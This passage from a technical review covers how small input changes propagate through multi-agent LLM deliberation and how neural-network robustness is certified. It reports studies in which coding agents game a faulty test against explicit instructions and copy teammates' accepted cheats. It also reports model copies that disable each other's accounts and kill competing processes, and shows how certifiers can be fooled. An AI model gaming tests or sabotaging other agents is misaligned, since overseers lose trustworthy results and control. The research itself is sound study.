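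The main experiment ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on a single graphics processor with all randomness removed. Repeated runs on the same input gave identical results, so any difference between runs had to come from the input. The researchers ran each scenario in 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same.

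At each round t they averaged the preferences of the five agents and computed D(t), the mean distance between these averages over all pairs of runs. If differences grow exponentially, the logarithm of D(t) rises in a straight line, and its slope λ measures how fast:

D(t) ≈ D(3) × e^(λ(t − 3))

The value of λ fitted to rounds 3 to 20 was positive in nearly all scenarios, and the committee's final recommendation often changed with the wording.

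In a second experiment, they repeated identical runs on commercial models at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Any variation the hosted services introduced served as the perturbation. The table gives the slopes for one health scenario and the growth they imply between rounds 3 and 20.

| Committee | Slope λ | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
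| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Models from several companies, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |
| Models from several companies, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |

Differences grow slowly in the last committee, taking about seven rounds to double, whereas they doubled every round in the earlier two-agent example of chaos. Shimao and colleagues call λ an operational index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

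The researchers wrongly describe the changed wording in the main experiment as a change in initial conditions. Every agent receives the scenario text again in every round, so the perturbation acts on all five agents 20 times. Runs could diverge because of this repeated difference in wording, even if the conversation itself amplified nothing.

Two comparisons still suggest that interaction plays a role. The recommendation often depended less on the wording when the agents judged the scenario once, without discussion. In the experiments on commercial models, cutting the number of earlier arguments that agents could see from 15 to 3 lowered λ in all four scenarios tested. This suggests that agents amplify differences by reusing earlier arguments. Neither comparison includes a single agent that reasons with itself for 20 rounds, so they don't separate the effect of having several agents from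 the effect of a long conversation.

A long conversation can amplify a small difference even when only one agent is involved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent based on Qwen3-32B, on the same task and at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but the next token differed. This led to a different first tool call, and only one run solved the task. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a reasoning model. After a slight disturbance, the model kept selecting the same tokens as in the undisturbed run for a while, and the difference in its internal state could even shrink. Once a different token appeared, the two runs diverged quickly.

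### Following one changed token through a committee

In a later paper, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the same researchers (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) used the same kind of committee and the same open model, but disturbed one agent at a single token instead of repeatedly. They added a small vector to the model's internal state while it was choosing that token, then let everything else run as usual. Before each test, they confirmed that the committee reproduced its original transcript exactly when they added nothing.

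They compared positions where the two highest-scoring tokens were nearly tied with positions where the leader was far ahead. At the near-ties, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 11.8 percent. Where the leader was far ahead, it did not change in any of 2,560 trials. The strongest disturbances were as large as the internal state itself, and excluding the two largest disturbance sizes lowered the share at near-ties to 3.7 percent. Disturbances that reduced the margin between the top two tokens changed the text in 43 percent of trials, compared with 2.5 percent for equally large ones that increased it. The margin argument predicts this behaviour.

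Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then took 15 of the changed texts from near-ties and let the committee continue to round 20. For the other four agents, the fifth agent's altered message was a small change in input. The transcripts stayed different in all 15 cases. An agent's stated preferences or the decision changed in four cases, and the committee's final decision changed in three.

Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on the claim that a small change in one agent can alter what a group does, and it shows that this can happen with fixed weights and no randomness. It also shows attenuation, because in 11 of the 15 cases the altered wording never affected a preference or the decision. The researchers selected the cases, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often such changes matter. They also note that they did not compare the committee with a matched single agent, so the experiment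 demonstrates propagation between agents but not amplification by the group.

Effects can also appear late. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested multi-agent workflows with corrupted inputs and found that some runs departed from the original immediately, while others did so only after several apparently normal steps. For instance, a slightly wrong number could pass extraction and validation and cause trouble only when an agent compared it with another number. An experiment that stops after one exchange would miss these delayed effects.

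Two other studies measure individual links in such a chain. *ValueFlow* (2026) shows one agent the answers of five others, pushes some of those answers towards an extreme and measures how far the agent's own answer moves. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) separately records how an error changes each agent's input and how that agent's output then changes. It combines these local responses along the workflow to predict the effect on the whole system. This resembles multiplying the gains of agents in a loop, but it uses gains estimated from measured responses instead of worst-case bounds.

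### When the changed words carry a message

A small edit can have a large effect because it carries important information. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty visible test, so no correct program could pass all the visible tests. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as one agent and counted again in every round.

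Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-Luna, which cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Some very small edits changed the agents' behaviour. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not shown the sentence. In another experiment, adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents that copied a cheat from 96 to 68 percent.

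These agents responded to the meaning of the words. A teammate's cheat shows them a method that works, and the label suggests that the system tolerates it. By contrast, Ye and colleagues' personas and Shimao and colleagues' rephrasings were intended to preserve meaning. *AgentDiff* (2026) found that, in single agents, rewrites that altered the meaning affected slightly more of the later steps than changes of presentation did.

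The agents' behaviour was still a fault, because the rule against cheating applied whatever the record contained. An agent that ignored the label would have done better. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But making a network less sensitive to small changes in wording would probably not help the other models, because any paraphrase would still contain the signal to cheat.

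Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled previous code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 percent of cases, and agents with none cheated in 2 percent.

Not all of this cheating was copying, since 14 percent of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing only honest teammates whose code had failed. Failures alone could therefore start new cases in the networks, and every network had a planted cheater, so there was no control. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent after three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

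False claims can spread in a similar way. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, estimated a reproduction number of 1.08 for unsupported claims among six agents, just above the threshold for self-sustaining spread. A defence that checked claims and isolated unreliable agents lowered it to 0.81. As in Vaid's experiments, the agents pass on content whose effect does not depend on exact wording.

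### Records from deployed systems

There is much less evidence from systems in actual use. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* summarises lessons Anthropic drew from building a multi-agent research system. One is that minor changes can cascade into large changes in behaviour, which makes faults hard to trace. Anthropic's experience of running such a system is relevant, but the summary does not identify a particular change, compare runs with and without it, or separate changes to the input from changes to the software.

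Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports controlled experiments. One, inspired by behaviour the company had observed in deployment, asked three copies of a model to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. Each copy assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes. The most recent models usually reached a truce, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98 percent of runs. The fighting arose because the agents' instructions directly conflicted, and it didn't require a slight change of input.

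Other experiments in the same report show how alike copies of a model behave. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents that shared a limited job queue all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. These results are consistent with the experiments in which near-identical committees diverged, because copies that receive similar input tend to act alike within a run, while a change in that input can lead the whole group to a different outcome in the next. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where pairs mostly cooperated when given one persona and mostly defected when given the other.

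None of these records shows that a small change in input caused a failure in a deployed system. To show this, an operator would have to store everything each agent received and rerun the system many times, with and without one altered message.

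## Proofs that bound a network's output

Unlike a failed attack, a proof can establish whether a network is locally robust at an input. If a neighbour's movement slightly shifts an agent's observation, a proof of robustness would show that the agent's next action stays the same.

### What a certifier guarantees

A certifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation size ε, and either issues a certificate of local robustness or issues no certificate. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if the network is locally robust wherever the program issues a certificate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never issues a certificate is sound. A complete certifier also produces a counterexample whenever it issues no certificate, that is, a perturbation within ε that changes the decision. When an incomplete certifier issues no certificate, the network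 may or may not be locally robust.

A certificate doesn't show that the decision is right. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a network that is confidently wrong at an input can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong nearby. Researchers therefore report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the network is correct and certified. This is a lower bound on the share on which it is correct and locally robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on that same share.

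The lower bound on robustness from certification can be far from the upper bound from attacks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a CIFAR-10 classifier under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.141. The certifier certified 46.1 percent of the test images, and attacks changed the decision on at least 33.4 percent. The remaining 20.5 percent are undecided. The network misclassified some of the certified images, so its verified robust accuracy was 36.0 percent, compared with a clean accuracy (on unaltered images) of 57.7 percent.

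### Why exact answers are expensive

Most certifiers handle networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. If we knew which units were on, the network would be a linear function, and its lowest output over a range of inputs would be easy to find. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. One common test case is a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each has 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

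A clever method can skip most of the cases, but probably not on every network. Mangal and colleagues credit Guy Katz and others with the 2017 proof that complete certification is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore lead to fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody knows of such a method.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has to make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns random puzzles of this kind into networks with one hidden layer. One can do it as follows:

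1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Each clause becomes a unit that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For "A or B or not C", this is ReLU(C − A − B).
3. Each variable x also gets two units that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

Suppose the network raises an alarm exactly when all these quantities are zero. Then some input raises the alarm if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A complete certifier either finds such an input or proves that none exists, so it also solves the puzzle. Networks trained on real data are usually much easier to certify than this worst case.

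### One small network and three bounds

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The network's answer is "yes" if y is above 0.7. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, so y = 1 and the answer is "yes". Could the answer change if each input moves by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.1)?

Interval propagation is the way to check this that requires the least computation. It computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Here x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. So h1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, h2 between 0.3 and 0.7, and y between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Because 0.6 is below the threshold, the method can't certify the answer.

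That lowest value never occurs. It combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 = 0.9, with the largest h2, which requires x1 = 1.1. A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Both units stay on throughout the range, so

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2

and y lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This range is exact, and it certifies the answer. In larger networks, certifiers keep track of such dependence with shapes called zonotopes and polyhedra, to which Albarghouthi (2021) devotes two chapters of *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*.

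The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a third bound. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. This is 2 for both the hidden and output layers, so the product is 4, although the network's true constant is 2. With the product as the bound, a perturbation of 0.1 can change y by at most 0.4, which again gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4 and no certificate.

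The result depends on the norm. Under ℓ2 each layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. Moving both inputs by 0.1 is an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.141, so y falls by at most 0.283 and stays at or above 0.717, which does certify the answer. Converting to ℓ2 usually stops helping when there are many inputs, because the same change to every input then has a much larger ℓ2 size.

### When a unit can be either on or off

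The exact range is easy to find in this example because both units stay on. If the input is instead (0.5, 0.5) and each number can change by up to 0.12, the argument of the second unit, z = x1 − x2, ranges from −0.24 to 0.24, so the unit may be on or off. Researchers call such a unit unstable.

Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph of an unstable ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most

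u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the line that joins the two ends of the graph. Here the upper line is 0.5z + 0.12. Replacing h2 by this line gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.12 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.12

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.38, where it equals 0.64. Interval propagation would give 0.52, so the relaxation gives a tighter bound, but that bound is still below 0.7.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by treating the two states of the unit as separate cases. If the unit is on, y = 2x2, which is at least 0.76. If it is off, h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.76. Since y is above the threshold in both cases, the answer is certified. In a larger network, the algorithm computes a relaxed bound for each case, drops the cases that the bound proves, and splits the others on another unit. It stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample.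 The number of cases can double with each split, so the computation can again grow exponentially. For networks with few inputs, certifiers often split the range of an input instead.

Solver-based methods write the whole network as constraints and pass them to a general-purpose program. A mixed-integer solver represents the state of the unstable unit by a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z, h2 ≤ 0.24a, h2 ≤ z + 0.24(1 − a)

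With a = 1 these constraints force h2 = z, and with a = 0 they force h2 = 0. The solver finds that the smallest possible y is 0.76. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the linear relaxation again and the minimum drops to 0.64. Other solvers use methods from logic. They check whether y ≤ 0.7 is possible by trying on-off states, and they record each combination that leads to a contradiction so as not to try it again.

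The strongest tools combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, propagates linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. The line that bounds each relaxed ReLU from below may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. It then branches, and for small networks it can call a mixed-integer solver.

Eleven teams entered that competition, up from eight the year before, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that runs an attack and then computes relaxed bounds,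 without branching, settled 1,551.

The winner's 94 percent is weak evidence about large models, because participants propose the questions and vote on which to include, and most of the networks have fewer than ten million weights. The largest has 138 million, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. The aircraft networks have five inputs and about 13,000 weights. Policies for simple particle games have eighteen inputs, and complete certification of them seems quite feasible, at least for one decision at a time.

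### From a margin to a certified radius

Lipschitz certificates avoid any search, because they need only the margin and a bound on how fast it can shrink. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive one for the ℓ2 norm. Suppose the network's top score is F_i, and let m_j = F_i − F_j be its lead over another score F_j at the original input. Then add a perturbation δ:

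1. By the layer-product bound, the last hidden layer changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the product of the norms ‖W‖ of the layers up to that point.
2. The lead F_i − F_j depends on that hidden layer only through w_i − w_j, the difference between two rows of the final weights. The lead therefore changes by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ times the change in the hidden layer.
3. Call the product of all these factors L_j. After the perturbation, the lead is at least m_j − L_j‖δ‖.
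4. If m_j > L_jε for every other score j, no perturbation of size up to ε can change the decision.

The certified radius is the smallest of the ratios m_j/L_j. If only a single constant K is known for the whole list of scores, the radius is the margin divided by √2·K under the ℓ2 norm, or by 2K under ℓ∞, because two scores can move in opposite directions. The constants need computing only once per network, and each certificate then takes one run of the network and a few subtractions.

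For an ordinary network, this radius is too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues' figures imply a Lipschitz bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet, so a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009. A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust either. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary classifier has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

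### Training for the bound

In the small example, interval propagation and the ℓ∞ layer product failed because the network computes 2x₂ in a roundabout way. A network with a single hidden unit, h = ReLU(2x₂), and output y = h gives the same output near (1, 0.5), and both methods find its exact range, 0.8 to 1.2. How loose a bound is therefore depends on the weights, and certified training favours weights for which an easily computed bound is tight.

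Training with interval bounds computes a range for each class's score on every training image, covering all perturbations up to ε. It then applies the usual penalty for errors to the worst combination, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. Adversarial training penalises only the perturbations that an attack finds, so it can miss the worst ones. Interval training accounts for all of them but also penalises outputs that can't occur, which tends to lower accuracy. Some methods therefore mix the two penalties.

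With Lipschitz bounds, the designer fixes the constant at 1, and training penalises any margin smaller than √2ε. A constant of 1 requires that no layer enlarges a change in its input. But if the layers shrink changes too much, the bound becomes loose and the network learns slowly. Many designs therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A penalty can make the weights nearly orthogonal. Other methods compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, or update the weights in steps that keep them orthogonal.

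Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the last approach in *LipNeXt*. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts by one position, because shifts preserve length exactly and require almost no computation. This let them train networks with up to 2 billion weights, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

Murray illustrates how much training matters. All the networks in the study were trained for Lipschitz certificates. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the Lipschitz method reached a verified robust accuracy of 79.5 percent. DeepPoly, which relaxes each unit separately, reached only 49.4 percent, although it had to cover a smaller set of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly did better, reaching 41.3 percent compared with 36.0 percent for the Lipschitz method.

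The table lists some of the best recent results. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images | Norm | ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Verified robust accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 41.9 | 28.4 | Ladner and colleagues |
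| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | Hu and colleagues |

The ℓ2 results look much better partly because they cover much smaller perturbations. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than 1/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.74, about twelve times as large.

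At an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, the verified accuracy of 35.5 percent is less than half of the 75.3 percent that the best adversarially trained model reaches under AutoAttack. Weak proofs explain only part of this gap, since the certified network is also much less accurate on unaltered images.

Progress under the ℓ2 norm has been steady. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) reported a verified robust accuracy of 67.1 percent on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. LipNeXt reaches 73.2 percent with the standard training data and 81.7 percent with additional computer-generated images. On ImageNet at 36/255, the 2-billion-weight LipNeXt model beats an earlier model with 86 million weights by only half a point, though only the smaller model was trained with generated images. The gain at ε = 1 is larger, from 14.2 to 22.4 percent.

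Verification time also limits the ℓ∞ results. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 2/255, one wider than the other. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 6.6 percent of images undecided for the narrower network and 14.3 percent for the wider one. The narrower network has higher verified robust accuracy (66.0 percent versus 60.3 percent), but the wider one may be more robust if most of the undecided images are robust.

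### Why attention is a problem

Language models are built from transformers, whose central operation, attention, has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention updates each token by taking a weighted average of all tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' values, so a change to one token is multiplied by the size of the others.

Take three tokens, each a single number, with values q, t and −t, and set all the learned weights to 1. When the first token is q = 0, its output changes at a rate of

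(1 + 2t²)/3

per unit of change in q. For t = 10 the rate is 67, and for t = 100 it is about 6,700. No single number bounds it for all inputs, so the margin formula has nothing to divide by.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs stay within a limited range, and relaxation methods can use this. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers, which several tools can handle under ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255. These transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and they classify only about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

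Other researchers change attention. One design replaces the product of two tokens with the negative of their squared distance, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant that grows with the length of the text. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled measure of the angle between tokens. It also replaces layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step whose sensitivity grows without limit as a token's values become nearly equal. According to Brau and colleagues, these designs have so far been more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows some design ideas from transformers but leaves out attention. Lipschitz certificates therefore aren't currently an option for agents built on large language models, but randomised smoothing, which gives statistical guarantees, doesn't depend on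 the architecture.

### Errors in certifiers

A correct proof doesn't guarantee robustness if the program that applies it has a bug. Many later studies build on a Lipschitz certifier by Leino and others, and Tobler and colleagues found three ways to fool it.

One flaw in the certifier appeared in networks with very small weights. Halving all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and doubling those in the next changes neither the network's output nor its true Lipschitz constant. After many repetitions, however, the certifier computed a constant that was far too small. Tobler and colleagues did this to a handwritten-digit network that had not been trained for robustness. The certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 percent at an ℓ2 size of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

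The second bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any ε. Such a tie is about as fragile as an input can be, and anyone who knows the weights can search for one. The third problem was rounding, which could turn the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights into zero.

Power iteration, the usual way of computing ‖W‖, is also unsafe. It repeatedly multiplies a test vector by the matrix until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Stopping early gives too small a value, which makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues instead used a method that approaches the norm from above. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof of the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding.

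Competition results also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The totals range from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a tool with a last-minute bug. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They can check a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it, so some false proofs may go unnoticed. To catch more of them, the organisers include puzzles with known answers and networks with hidden counterexamples. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

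### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Even a flawless certifier can issue a false certificate if its proof assumes exact arithmetic but the network runs on rounded numbers. Rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network as it runs has no Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz bounds are not always loose enough to absorb these small errors. Murray tested the formally verified certifier and found counterexamples for all three image classifiers examined.

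For normally trained networks in the usual 32-bit format, the counterexamples were harmless because they occurred only at ℓ2 sizes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But near one million, the 32-bit format can only represent multiples of 0.0625, so small differences between scores get lost. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. For the CIFAR-10 classifier,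 the number was 370, or 7.9 percent of the certified images.

Murray's own certifier adds a term E_j to the condition for a certificate:

m_j > L_jε + E_j

E_j bounds how much rounding can change the top score's lead, both at the input and anywhere within ε of it. This certifier rejected all the known false certificates. It lowered verified robust accuracy from 95.4 to 95.2 percent for the digit classifier and from 36.0 to 17.0 percent for CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual rounding errors beforehand raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5 percent. The certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. A proof-checking program has verified the theory behind it, but not the code.

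In the 16-bit format float16, the certifier proves nothing for any of the networks. Its error bound grows with the product of the number of terms in each sum and the format's relative rounding error. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this product is already 1.5, so the bound allows errors larger than the sum itself. ERAN, the tool Murray used for comparison, also proved nothing in this format. These failures may be due more to loose bounds than to weaknesses in the networks, because the float16 counterexamples Murray found were all at sizes below 0.01. LipNeXt's training used another 16-bit format, bfloat16, whose rounding is eight times as coarse. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as on the final check.

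## Guarantees from random sampling, and guarantees for text

Randomised smoothing only requires running a network many times on noisy copies of an input, and needs no bound on any of the network's layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work builds on.

### How votes become a radius

The method starts with an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and builds a new one from it, the smoothed classifier. At an input x, the smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier picks most often when every number in x receives an independent random shift. The shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nobody can average over all possible noise, so the certification procedure takes samples:

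1. Make 100 noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and note the most common class, A.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on the true probability of A, by a method whose bound is too high at most one time in 1,000.
4. If p_A is above one half, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

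The radius, in the ℓ2 norm, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure simply sets p_B to 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No perturbation smaller than 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

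The guarantee holds because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. The base classifier therefore sees much the same images in both cases. To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues look for the least favourable base classifier: among all those that choose A for 90 percent of the noisy copies of x, the one that chooses A least often for copies of x + δ. It turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of A at the perturbed input is

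Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, at which point another class can win. Every other base classifier does at least as well, whatever its size or design.

The margin argument applies here too. The function Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so averaging over noise gives the small constant that ordinary networks lack. The radius is the margin between the two transformed probabilities divided by twice that constant. No larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone, because for any larger perturbation, the answer would change for some base classifier with the same probabilities.

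### Cost and results on images

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation, so anyone who relies on the certificate has to take a vote for every decision. A vote needs fewer samples than a certificate. Voting with 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the program abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. A perturbation within the certified radius, chosen to push the vote towards a tie, can also make the program abstain.

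Certificates need many samples because the bound on p_A has to hold with high confidence. At σ = 0.5, a 90% vote for A certifies a radius of 0.38 with 100 copies and 0.63 with 100,000. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying a set of 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours of processor time.

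*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast. Its method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. Unlike a count of sampled votes, this calculation has a known error probability only if someone also bounds the approximation's error.

A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), a classifier with σ = 0.25 got 86.6 percent of unaltered images right but had no certificates at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it got 48.0 percent right and had certificates at that radius for 19.3 percent. Their method, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, therefore uses a second network to set the noise level for each image. The proof still works if the noise level stays the same throughout the certified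 region, so they smooth and certify the second network too. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add up.

The base classifier must also recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, while most recent work first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually cleaning up random noise. The cleaned image can differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes these errors especially harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images on which each smoothed classifier was both correct and certified.

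| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 19 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Noise removal, σ = 0.5 for all images | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 | Sun and colleagues |
| Noise removal, σ chosen for each image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| Noise removal, training on harmful errors | 74 | 64 | 40 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

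Choosing the noise for each image made certificates possible at radius 2, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at the smaller radii. The results in the last row come from only 100 images, so the 64 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine points. Even so, smoothing does much better than the deterministic methods, whose best result at radius 1 was LipNeXt's 22.4 percent. A perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel value across its full range or a thousand values by 8/255 each. Spread evenly over a whole image, it would change each value by less than 1/255.

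### Which changes to a text a certificate covers

Words are discrete, so smoothing a text classifier requires a different kind of noise from adding small numbers to the input. Text also has no natural counterpart to ε, so each certificate covers an explicit set of changes. This set only roughly matches the changes that preserve meaning.

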